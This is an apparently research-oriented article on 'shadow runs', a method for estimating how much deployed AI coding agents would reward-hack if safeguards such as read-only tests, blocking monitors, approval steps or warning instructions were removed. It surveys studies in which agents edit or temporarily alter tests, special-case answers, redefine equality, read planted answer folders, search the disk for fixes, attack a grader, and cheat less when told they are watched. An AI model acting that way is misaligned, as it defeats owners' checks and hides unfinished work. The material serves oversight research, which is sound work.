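# Using shadow runs to estimate how much deployed AI agents would cheat without their safeguards

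## What a shadow run estimates and why deployment logs do not show it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, issuing commands to software tools and reading the results until it declares the task finished. Coding agents already edit files, run tests and submit work this way with little supervision. Their owners usually judge the result by something easy to measure, such as whether automated tests pass. An agent cheats when it meets the measured goal in a way the owner did not intend and would reject. Researchers also call this reward hacking, because an agent that does it in training earns the reward without doing the work.

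A coding agent asked to fix a function so that its tests pass can either fix the function or change what the tests expect. The owner can prevent test edits by making the test files read-only. That setting is a safeguard, which here means any protection whose effect someone wants to measure, such as file permissions, human approval of actions, a monitor that blocks actions, or just an instruction.

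Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of this safeguard in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of how readily models exploit test cases. Hiding the tests altogether cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary version of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored legitimate performance and stopped agents from editing them, which mattered most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer (special-casing), or by redefining "equals" so that a wrong answer passes (operator overloading).

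A shadow run measures how much difference a safeguard makes in real use. The tester rebuilds a task the agent met in deployment inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), has the agent repeat it with the safeguard off or weakened, and compares the result with a run in which the safeguard is on. Nobody uses the output. Containment, the isolation that keeps the run from affecting the outside world, stays in place even when the safeguard under study is off.

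A shadow run keeps the agent the same and changes the safeguards around it. This differs from what software engineers call "shadow mode", in which a new version of a system receives live traffic alongside the old one, users see only the old version's answers, and the engineers compare the two. The nearest published procedure also changes the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) kept the opening of real ChatGPT conversations fixed and had a different model write the next reply. No published study appears to run the full comparison, with a safeguard removed, on real deployment tasks, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of it.

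### The quantity to estimate

Statisticians describe this kind of question with potential outcomes, a notation for what would happen to the same case under two treatments. For task i, let Yᵢ(on) equal 1 if the agent completes a cheat with the safeguard active and 0 if it does not, and let Yᵢ(off) record the same thing with the safeguard absent. The target is the average difference over the deployment's tasks:

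τ = average of [ Yᵢ(off) − Yᵢ(on) ]

Live deployment reveals one of the two values for each task. If the safeguard was on, the log contains Yᵢ(on), and Yᵢ(off) is missing for every task. (Language models sample their output, so an agent may cheat on one attempt at a task and not on the next. Y can then stand for the probability of cheating over repeats, and nothing else in the argument changes.)

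Each task falls into one of four patterns, shown here for the read-only tests with invented counts out of 1,000 tasks.

| Y(on) | Y(off) | What the agent does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works honestly either way | 935 |
| 1 | 1 | Special-cases the tests either way | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | Edits the tests, but only when it can | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | Finds another cheat because editing fails | 5 |

With the safeguard on, 25 tasks end in cheating, and with it off, 60 do, so τ is 35 in 1,000. The deployment log records only the 25. It would record the same 25 if the third row had 0 or 400 tasks instead of 40, because a record of completed cheating doesn't distinguish tasks the agent would always do honestly from tasks where only the file permissions stopped it from cheating.

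Safeguards do sometimes provoke bad behaviour, as in the last row. *AgentGuard* (2026), which evaluates a set of learned guardrails for coding agents, allows for such cases. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded executions, covering 100 tasks, with the behaviour of the same agent unguarded. They recorded a safety gain where the guardrails prevented an abnormal action and a safety loss where the guardrails introduced one that the baseline lacked. Abnormal actions are a wider class than cheating, but the same method applies. Y(off) − Y(on) can be negative for a single task, and an estimate of τ has to count those tasks against the safeguard. In 55 of the executions the agent also left harmless work undone, which τ does not measure.

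### Why blocked attempts are a poor substitute

Many logs record failed attempts to cheat as well as completed cheats. An attempt is any action aimed at cheating, and the cheat is completed if the action takes effect. For example, a write to a read-only test file that fails can still appear in the log as evidence of an attempt. Counting these failed attempts can overestimate or underestimate how much cheating the safeguard prevented.

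A count of cheating attempts can overstate how many tasks involve cheating, because one task may produce many attempts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM code bases, with three runs each. To block cheating, Gui gave the agents no network access and read-only access to the code, and removed from the version history every later commit that might contain the real fix. Cheating meant trying to get information that postdates the task's starting point or encodes the answer. Gui counted routine browsing of the history and recalling a fix from training as honest. Just checking whether a path was writable counted as a failure to follow instructions, which Gui treated as neither cheating nor honest work.

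In one run, the model GLM-5.3-flash recalled that a fix existed upstream and tried to download the current source. It retried in case the connection had failed silently, searched the local copy for later commits, found nothing and worked out the repair by analysis. Someone tallying commands would count that run several times. The run can add at most one to the average that defines τ, and perhaps zero, since an agent that finds a fix may still not use it. Labelling also introduces errors. On a task about a broken build configuration, every model inspected the installed packages. This matches a pattern in Gui's list of cheats, but Gui concluded that it was ordinary engineering.

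The same traces also show how much a record of completed cheating can miss. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer, and some searched the version history, then git's raw object store, then the whole disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour was the package inspection. The testbed held no answer to find, so a log of successful recoveries would give Opus 4.8 the same score as the models that searched the whole disk. Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty, which attracts attempts, so the frequencies are weak evidence about everyday work. The study also did not include a version with the routes left open, so it is unknown how many attempts would have succeeded.

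In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested agents in a simulated bank with and without a safeguard. The agents had to obey a limit of $1,000 per transfer and were not allowed to split a payment to get around it. The software either blocked forbidden transfers or recorded them and let them through. On the prompts that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with the block on, and completed one in 41% of cases with the block off. Using the blocked attempts to predict how often the agent would break the rules without the block would have overestimated the rate by a factor of two.

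Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as violations that enforcement suppressed, which is hard to accept because the 41% comes from the regime in which the software blocked nothing. In their own example, the model split $2,000 into two payments when nothing was blocked but tried to send the whole sum at once when blocking was on, which suggests that its behaviour changed. But both regimes used the same prompt, and the researchers set the model to pick its most likely output every time, so its first action should have been the same in both. Something unreported may have differed between them. The experiment is good evidence that attempts and unprotected completions are different quantities, but weak evidence of how much they differ.

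Counting blocked attempts can also greatly underestimate how much an agent would cheat without safeguards. An agent that sees the tests are read-only may never try to edit them, so the log contains no attempt. Ghosh (2026) measured a similar effect in *Truthgate*, using *ImpossibleBench* tasks in which one test expects a wrong value, so a model can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's standing instructions and reran the tasks.

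| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The model was free to special-case in all of these conditions, and in each it solved 28 or 29 of the 30 ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. The notice removed cheating from 16 of the 60 tasks, but a log from the "recorded" condition would show only six cheats and no blocked attempts. Counting blocked attempts would therefore miss the notice's effect. A later rerun of both conditions side by side gave nearly the same gap, 24 cheats against 6.

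A safeguard can prevent cheating by blocking the agent's attempts, or deter it by showing signs of oversight that lead the agent not to try. Ghosh's figures fit deterrence, but the most effective sentence stated the rule without mentioning an observer. Part of the effect may therefore come from the reminder rather than from an expectation of being caught, and Ghosh notes that the data cannot separate the two. The figures also cover only one model on short, single-function problems.

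Even with the safeguard on, a log can miss cheating if it isn't detailed enough. In three of Ghosh's Sonnet runs, the agent edited the test file so that the impossible check would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file with its next command. The finished files looked untouched, so the edit appeared only in a record of every tool call. Many owners keep much less detailed records.

### Silent failure and open removal

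When a safeguard also deters cheating, it can be "off" in two ways. In a silent failure, the safeguard no longer blocks the agent, but the agent still sees signs of it. For example, a configuration error might leave the test files writable while the agent's instructions still describe them as read-only. An open removal takes away both the block and the signs, as when the owner drops the rule and the instructions no longer mention it. An agent that never tries to edit files it believes are locked will behave much the same after a silent failure, but may behave very differently after an open removal.

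The notation extends easily. Write Y(block, signs) for the outcome when both are present, and so on. Then, averaging over tasks:

prevention = Y(no block, signs) − Y(block, signs)

deterrence = Y(no block, no signs) − Y(no block, signs)

If a safeguard fails without the agent knowing, the owner loses only its prevention effect, but if it is openly removed, the owner loses its deterrence effect too. Yu and colleagues designed their two regimes to look identical to the agent, so their comparison is evidence about prevention. Ghosh's conditions differed only in what the instructions said, so they are evidence about deterrence. To measure prevention on real tasks, a tester can use an inert safeguard, which looks active to the agent but blocks nothing.

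Which figure an owner needs depends on the decision. A team worried about misconfigured permissions needs the effect of silent failure, while a team considering dropping an approval step because it slows everyone down needs the effect of open removal. The two can blur within a session, since an agent whose first edit to a "locked" file succeeds has learned that the lock is broken and may act on that. A study still has to choose one, because causal inference normally assumes that a treatment comes in a single version. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) lists this condition under the name of consistency. A study that mixes the two kinds of "off" violates it and produces an average that estimates neither effect.

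### Why old logs cannot be reweighted

Companies already hold large stores of logs, which they might use to avoid the effort of a shadow run. The obvious method to try is off-policy evaluation, a family of statistical methods that use the records of one decision rule (a "policy") to predict how another would have performed. The usual version weights each record by the probability that the new policy would make the recorded choice, divided by the probability that the old policy made it. If an owner had switched the safeguard off at random in a tenth of sessions, each of those sessions would count ten times, and the weighted average would estimate how much the agent would cheat without the safeguard.

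If the safeguard was on in every session, the denominator is zero. The method requires every kind of case to have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* points out that without it, weighted estimators fail because they divide by zero. A model fitted to the recorded cases likewise has to extrapolate to ones it never covered. Common repairs trim the data or change the weights. According to *DOLCE* (2025), these typically change the population under study or avoid point claims about the part with no data. For an always-on safeguard, the missing data is how the agent behaves when the safeguard is off, which is what the method is supposed to estimate.

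Logs are more informative when a rule decides who gets the safeguard. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura et al., 2022) studies deterministic logging policies, such as an online marketplace that sends a coupon only to customers whose predicted response is high enough. Customers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them reveals the coupon's effect near the cutoff. To extend the result to everyone, the method assumes that the effect is the same for all customers. A company that made tests read-only just in repositories above some risk score could use the same comparison, but the assumption of a constant effect would be hard to justify, because the safeguard may well matter most in the riskiest repositories. A company that makes tests read-only everywhere has no cutoff to compare across. An accidental outage would supply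 some unprotected sessions, but outages are not random, and whatever caused one may also have changed the work being done.

Another idea is to treat the unprotected agent as a new policy and reweight the individual actions in the log. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a LessWrong post, tried this in an easy setting. It used several Wordle players trained from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The game allowed only 156 words, so every action's probability could be computed exactly. An honest player supplied 2,000 logged games and guessed randomly 15% of the time so that no word had zero probability. The cheating players were trained to imitate a scripted teacher, after seven attempts to produce cheating through reinforcement learning had failed. They scored higher than the honest player on a flawed measure of progress and lower on a true one that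 rewards quick solutions. One of them solved more games than the honest player, so it would have looked better on success rate alone.

The effective sample size, the share of logged games that still count after weighting, measures how much of the log remains usable for a new player. It was 0.00 for all three cheating players tested. It was 0.64 for a player that differed only slightly and harmlessly from the honest one, and for that player the log-based estimate of the flawed score was accurate to about 0.01. A low effective sample size is not necessarily a sign of cheating, since a player that had simply become better at Wordle scored 0.03, also below the reliability threshold of 0.05 set in advance. A plainly worse player passed with 0.12.

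The author then compared one cheating player with a benign one at a similar statistical distance from the logged behaviour, and none of six diagnostics met the preset test for being specific to cheating. Another signal, the share of guesses that the honest player would almost never make, separated the harmful players from the harmless ones. The author presents it only as a candidate, because a player could cheat using ordinary-looking guesses and avoid detection. In every case, the author determined that a player was cheating by having it play the game.

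This study used a single seed and a tiny model, and it did not test estimators that combine weighting with a fitted model of the outcome. Even so, its setting was easier than deployment. Wordle lasts at most six moves, while an agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls, as Williams and colleagues note, and the probability ratios multiply at each step. The logging player also made random guesses on purpose, so its logs included at least a few unusual moves. Logs of a coding agent whose tests are read-only contain no successful edits to a test file, so they cannot show what the agent would have done after one.

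## Choosing which safeguard to remove and how to detect cheating

Old logs cannot show what an agent does without a safeguard, so a tester has to run the agent without it. Most deployments have several safeguards. A coding agent may face read-only tests, a written rule against special-casing, a second model that watches its commands, and a person who approves the final change. The tester has to decide which to remove, and then recognise cheating in the same way whether or not they are there.

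### What "off" and "weakened" mean

| Safeguard | Example | Off | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limit | Test files are read-only | The agent can write to them | Only some test files are locked |
| Check on intermediate steps | A script recomputes each step's output | Only the final result counts | The script checks one step in five, or only the file format |
| Approval | A person or model confirms each code change | Changes go through unconfirmed | The approver sees a summary instead of the full change |
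| Blocking monitor | A second model stops suspicious commands | Nothing stops a command | The monitor needs stronger suspicion before it blocks |
| Instruction | "Do not special-case tests" | The sentence is gone | A vaguer sentence replaces it |

Removing a safeguard should leave the agent in the situation it would face if the owner had never added the safeguard. Making read-only test files writable does that. Telling the agent that it may edit them adds a temptation that the deployment lacks, so the study would overstate how much cheating the file permissions prevent.

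Some safeguards also affect honest work. With a check on intermediate steps, the agent learns that something is wrong whether it fabricated a file or just made a mistake. Without the check, honest mistakes also go uncorrected for longer, so the tester should record them separately from cheating.

When the safeguard is an approval step, the protected arm needs a reviewer, either a person or another model. A reviewer who knows that nobody will use the output may approve changes they would normally question, which makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. Putting the requests in the reviewer's ordinary queue reduces this problem. In the unprotected arm, the tester can either keep the approval step but approve every request automatically, or remove the step openly.

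An instruction doesn't block any actions, so switching it off means deleting it. The definition of cheating has to stay the same after the deletion. If the owner would reject special-cased code, then special-casing counts as cheating in both arms, even though only one arm's agent was told not to do it.

The instructions left in the prompt affect what a shadow run measures. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Half the runs included an extra warning against leaked data and similar shortcuts. The agents cheated in 60.2% of runs without the warning and 54.0% with it. This difference measures the effect of adding one more warning to existing rules, because even the prompt without the warning told agents not to use the test labels in their solutions. The effect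 also varied widely between models. The warning cut GPT-5.4's cheating rate by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with it.

In a preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues instead deleted four explicit prohibitions from the existing prompt for a task in which agents train a small language model. The agents cheated in four of five runs without those prohibitions and in none of four runs with the full rules. The runs used different base models and time limits, so they only suggest that the original rules prevented much of the cheating.

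### Removing one safeguard, several or all

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested four safeguards separately and together. The benchmark gives 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Its basic environment leaves grading scripts and helpful metadata within the agent's reach, which Thaman argues is common in public benchmarks. In one log-search task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. When the file was out of reach, the same agent did the search.

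That fix, reduced file access, was one of the four measures. Hardened boundaries protect the grading files and reject malformed output. Step verification recomputes intermediate results. Randomised outputs make intermediate files harder to fake by changing file names or adding a random code that must be carried through those files.

| Measures in place | Runs with an exploit | Share of the unprotected rate |
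|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 1.00 |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 0.80 |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 0.68 |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 0.63 |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 0.58 |
| All four | 0.8% | 0.12 |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 points of exploitation there was to prevent. So the measures must overlap, with more than one of them able to stop the same exploit. A simple way to allow for overlap is to suppose that each measure lets through a fixed share of exploits, whatever else is in place. The shares then multiply:

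6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 1.3%

The observed rate was lower, at 0.8%. Whether this shows that the measures reinforce each other depends on the number of runs, which Thaman does not give for each row. The general design implies about 275 scored results per model, or roughly 3,600 per condition, and the reported 95% interval for the combined reduction (4.8 to 6.6 points) is consistent with that size. At that size, 0.8% is about 29 exploits and 1.3% would be about 46.

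The predicted 1.3% is uncertain because it is calculated from five measured rates. If every row had the full 3,600 independent runs, the prediction would have a 95% range of roughly 0.8% to 2.1%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. With fewer runs in the single-measure rows, the range would be wider. The figures are good evidence that the four measures together work better than any one of them. They are consistent with simple multiplication and don't establish any extra benefit from the combination. The unprotected rate of 6.5% should also be treated with caution, because the plain average of the 13 models' published rates is 4.6% and Thaman does not explain the difference.

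Thaman added each measure to a bare system. The owner of a deployed agent usually has the safeguards in place already and wants to know what would happen if one were removed. Adding a safeguard and removing it can change the exploit rate by different amounts, even when the safeguard works equally well in both cases. Adding hardened boundaries to the bare system cut exploits from 6.5% to 3.8%, a fall of 2.7 points. Under the multiplying model, removing them from the fully protected system would raise exploits from 1.3% to 2.2%, a rise of only 0.9 points, because the other three measures would already have stopped most of the exploits that hardened boundaries catch.

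When two safeguards block the same kind of cheating, removing only one can show no effect. Suppose the test files are read-only and the grader also replaces them with clean copies before scoring. If the owner only makes the files editable, the grader still undoes the agent's edits, and if the owner only turns off the replacement, the agent still can't edit the files. Neither change leads to extra cheating, so the owner might decide both safeguards are useless and remove them, which would let the agent cheat by editing the tests.

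The reverse happens when two safeguards close different routes to the same answer. If an agent can find a fix either online or in the version history, cutting off the network achieves little while the history stays open. Adding one safeguard at a time to an unprotected system could therefore show little effect from either, even though removing either one from the fully protected system would reopen a route to the answer.

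Dependencies like this can surprise the people who built the system. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) removed defensive modules one at a time from a protected agent and measured how often attacks on it succeeded. Each removal added 96 to 97.5 percentage points to the success rate of the attack that the module was meant to stop. Removing one module, the governor, also raised the success rate of a different attack from 0% to 97%, contrary to the study's prediction. The study tested attacks on an agent, not cheating by one, but safeguards against cheating could depend on each other in the same way.

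Testing every combination of safeguards would show how they interact, but the number of arms doubles with each safeguard, so four safeguards need 16 arms. A smaller plan tests the full set, the full set minus each safeguard in turn, and no safeguards, which takes six arms for four safeguards. The tester can then add an arm that removes any pair that seems to block the same way of cheating. Someone deciding whether to drop one safeguard can use the result from the arm without it. The arm with no safeguards shows how much the agent would cheat if all of them failed.

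Each arm should differ from its comparison only in the safeguards under study. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compared an undefended language-model application with two versions that each had one family of defences, then with a version that had both families and two extra controls. This design can isolate the effect of each family alone but not how the two interact, because the extra controls in the last version could account for any additional benefit.

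### Weakening an instruction in steps

Instructions are easy to weaken gradually. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did this by having five models attempt each of 89 command-line and coding tasks under five prompts. They put an admin folder with the reference solution and grading tests where the agent could find it, and counted any access to those files as a hack.

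The prompt labelled "Ablation" is the ordinary task prompt with no warning, although researchers normally use that word for removing a part from a complete system. The L0 prompt warns that the environment may contain a vulnerability and asks the agent to avoid it. L1 says that the vulnerability may be an information leak. L2 forbids opening files that contain solutions or tests, and L3 names the admin folder and forbids reading it.

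| Model | Ablation (no warning) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The table, read from right to left, shows an instruction being weakened and then removed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replacing the specific ban with the general warning raises hacking from zero to about 16%, and deleting the warning as well raises it to about 35%. A study that replaced the ban with the warning but never deleted the warning would miss more than half of the instruction's effect.

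Gemini's hacking rate was 12 percentage points higher with the general warning than with no warning. The warning may have prompted it to look for something to exploit, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the difference could also be chance. When all five models are pooled, the hacking rate falls from 36% to 26% with the warning, which doesn't describe any of them well. Without Gemini, the pooled rate falls from 33% to 18%. A shadow run therefore has to use the model that the owner deploys.

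The near-zero rates under the L2 and L3 prompts show only that agents rarely accessed the planted files. Those prompts name the files or describe them closely, and the detector counts only access to them, so an agent that avoided the folder but cheated in some other way would count as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore treat all their rates as lower bounds.

Rates also don't carry over from one kind of cheating to another. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on *ImpossibleBench*, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four, though it had the highest rate of the four when the temptation was a folder of answers. Like Thaman's experiment, these tests used benchmarks and not deployment traffic. The results show that a safeguard's effect varies with the model, the wording and the available cheat, but an owner cannot assume that a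 19-point effect on a benchmark would hold for a company's own work.

### Recording cheating the same way in every arm

A detector should work equally well whether the safeguard is on or off. A tester who finds attempted test edits by searching for "permission denied" errors will miss them once the files are writable, because the errors no longer occur. Recording every write to the test files works in both arms. Roth and colleagues used file watchers that logged each access to the planted files, whichever prompt the agent had received.

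The detection rules in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* are less clearly separate from the safeguards. Thaman lists reading the metadata folder as an exploit "under 'reduced file access' condition", but in a worked example, the monitor also flags such reads in the ordinary environment. If a rule applied in only one condition, part of the measured difference between conditions would come from the rule. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. This suggests the detector is accurate overall, but the check pools all conditions, so it doesn't show whether the detector was equally accurate in each.

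The detector also has to be inaccessible to the agent. During development of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded its work. The developers had left out the criteria for a successful submission, and the agent attacked the grader instead of completing the task. An agent that can do this could also alter the record of whether it cheated.

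#### Borderline cases and attempts

Some behaviour is hard to classify, and how it is classified can affect the measured cheating rate more than the safeguard does. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents competition problems with editable tests. On 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of its submissions. In another 20.7%, it wrote a heuristic, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues considered heuristics undesirable but did not class them as reward hacking. Counting them would have raised the reward hacking rate to about 23%.

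Writing down a rule before anyone sees the results helps keep such choices consistent between arms. Under the rule in *BAITBENCH*, a run counts as cheating only if the exploit affects the submitted solution. The judge separately records runs where the agent only explored the exploit. Even with this rule, on a task whose data contained nothing to learn, one of the two judge models labelled 11.7% of runs as cheating and the other labelled 21.0%.

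Cheating is harder to identify with the planted admin folder. According to its README, the files validate the benchmark, but the text that Roth and colleagues reproduce contains no instruction to keep out. Claude Opus 5, with no warning in its prompt, read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. Owners would disagree about whether that was cheating or ordinary use of the files they had supplied. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. The owner should decide what the task permits and apply the same rule in every arm.

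The tester also needs to count attempted and completed cheats separately. In *EvilGenie*, Claude sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, which is an attempt but not a completed cheat. Thaman's exploit rate combines the two, since it counts a write to a protected file as tampering even if the agent gains nothing from it. If a lock made every such edit fail, the combined rate could stay the same even though no cheat would have succeeded.

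Repeated attempts to cheat within a run count only once, and linked tasks should not be treated as independent observations either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games and access to a hidden answer file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Counting each game separately would therefore count one decision to cheat several times.

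#### Judges and human reviewers

File records don't always show whether an agent cheated, so many studies ask a language model to judge the transcript. The judge model, its prompt and its threshold should be the same in every arm. *Incident-Arena* had four judge models score the same 2,272 trials. One judge, Astra, labelled many more trials suspicious than the others did. The judges agreed more on how suspicious trials were relative to each other than on which ones to label suspicious. If a tester used a strict judge in one arm and a lenient one in the other, the difference between the judges could look like an effect of the safeguard.

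Judges can agree closely when the cheat is well defined. The two main judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, put the overall cheating rate at 59.5%, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. Judges that agree can still be wrong, though, because they can make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers should check a random sample of runs from each arm, including runs that the detector passed as honest. They should not know which arm a run came from, because seeing a rule against special-casing may lead them to judge borderline code more harshly. Before review, the tester can remove the safeguard's instructions and error messages from the transcripts and shuffle the runs together. Some transcripts will still reveal the arm, for example when an agent complains that a file is locked. For those runs, reviewers can instead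 judge the submitted code and a neutral list of the agent's actions. The reviews also give the detector's error rates in each arm, which the tester needs to correct the final estimate.

#### When the monitor was also the measuring instrument

A blocking monitor causes a particular problem because its alerts are often the owner's only record of cheating. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, the agent tries to cheat in 50. The monitor blocks 40 of these attempts and misses 10, which succeed. In 15 of the 40 blocked tasks, the agent then cheats in another way that the monitor misses. Cheating therefore succeeds in 25 tasks with the monitor on and in all 50 with it off, so the monitor prevents cheating in 25 tasks.

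| How the tester measures cheating | Monitor on | Monitor off | Apparent effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count alerts, with the monitor shut down in the "off" arm | 40 | 0 | 40 fewer |
| Let the monitor watch without blocking in the "off" arm, and count cheats it saw succeed | 0 | 40 | 40 more |
| Use a separate detector that finds every completed cheat | 25 | 50 | 25 more |

Cheating doubles when the monitor is removed, but the first method shows a decrease because nothing is left to raise alerts. Running the monitor silently corrects the direction but still overstates the monitor's benefit. The monitor cannot detect the 15 cheats that the agent switched to after being blocked, so the estimate counts those tasks as prevented cheating. The monitor also misses the same 10 cheats in both arms, but these don't affect the difference between them.

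A separate detector needs evidence that the monitor does not use. If the monitor reads the agent's commands, the detector might compare the final files with the originals and run hidden tests on the result. But hidden tests can misclassify solutions. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests, and some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual input.

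## Drawing tasks that represent the deployment

A shadow run estimates the average of Y(off) − Y(on) over the deployment's tasks, so the result depends on which tasks the tester repeats. A tester who repeats only the tasks where a monitor raised an alert gets the average for those tasks. To estimate the average for the whole deployment, the tester has to define which tasks it includes, draw from them at random and keep track of any drawn tasks that drop out.

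### Defining the population

The definition of the population should name a product, a group of users, a period and a unit. One example is "every change request that employees gave the internal coding agent between 1 and 28 September". A result for that population may not hold for customers, or for the same employees in December.

For agents, the hardest part of drawing tasks is deciding what counts as one task. Logs usually divide work into sessions, each the transcript of one conversation between a developer and an agent, but a session often isn't one task. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned recorded sessions into test tasks. About 14% of the tasks drew on more than one session, for example because the developer planned a change in one and built it in another. The logs also linked each saved version of the code to every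 session open at the time, including unrelated side conversations. Opening messages often don't fully specify the task either. In 87.6% of the tasks, the developer added, clarified or revised requirements later. Lu and colleagues therefore grouped sessions and code changes into "work episodes", each with one engineering goal. An episode suits a shadow run because an owner would accept or reject the work as a whole.

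The unit also determines how much each piece of work counts. If the tester draws user messages at random, a task with 20 messages is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a task with one. The result is a rate per message, which will be higher than the rate per task if long tasks involve more cheating.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation as a model

The best published procedure to copy is the one Williams and colleagues used to forecast how a new ChatGPT model would behave. It has five steps.

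1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment like the real one.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and calculate how often each kind occurs.
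5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the rates.

This procedure changes the model but not the safeguards. A shadow run can use the same kind of random draw, but only the arm with safeguards can be checked against live traffic, because the deployment never runs without them.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Even at this scale, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A shadow run that repeats whole agent tasks will usually be much smaller. With 1,000 tasks, a behaviour must occur in at least 0.3% of tasks for the tester to have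 at least a 95% chance of seeing an example.

The main study covered ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software uses the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also left out conversations with file attachments, because the processing software couldn't handle them. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

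These exclusions remove much of the work that matters for studying cheating by agents. A separate experiment did use about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues sampled them uniformly from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code. The results may not apply to outside customers, or to work whose code state OpenAI had not saved.

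### Recording what drops out

Filters can remove most of a log before anyone draws a sample. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studied coding agents that go beyond what their users asked for. Lim and Neo started with 5,851 sessions from the public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which was gathered from open-source developers. Five filters reduced these to 716 sessions, from which they took 100. The filters kept only English sessions from Claude Code in which the agent had written all the code, and removed sessions set aside for another test or already labelled as containing misbehaviour.

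Removing known misbehaviour made sense for Lim and Neo, who wanted clean starting points for new scenarios. Doing so in a shadow run would bias the estimate, because the tasks where agents have already misbehaved may be the ones where the safeguard matters most. By contrast, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) kept only sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, because its test of simulated users needed such objections. A shadow run on those sessions would probably overstate cheating in ordinary work.

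Lim and Neo report only the number of sessions left after all five filters, so a reader can't tell which filter removed the most. A tester can avoid this by drawing the random sample from the full log before filtering, then recording every reason each dropped task was excluded. If 300 of 1,000 sampled tasks are dropped, the tester can estimate that the study misses about 30% of the deployment's tasks, and can explain why. Replacing each dropped task with the next usable one keeps the sample size up but hides this information unless the tester counts the replacements.

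### Drift and the case for recent traffic

The work people give an agent changes over time, and so can the rate of misbehaviour, even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared week-to-week variation within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category of misbehaviour, but the change between deployments was larger among the categories that varied most. OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and made other adjustments during the deployments, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from users.

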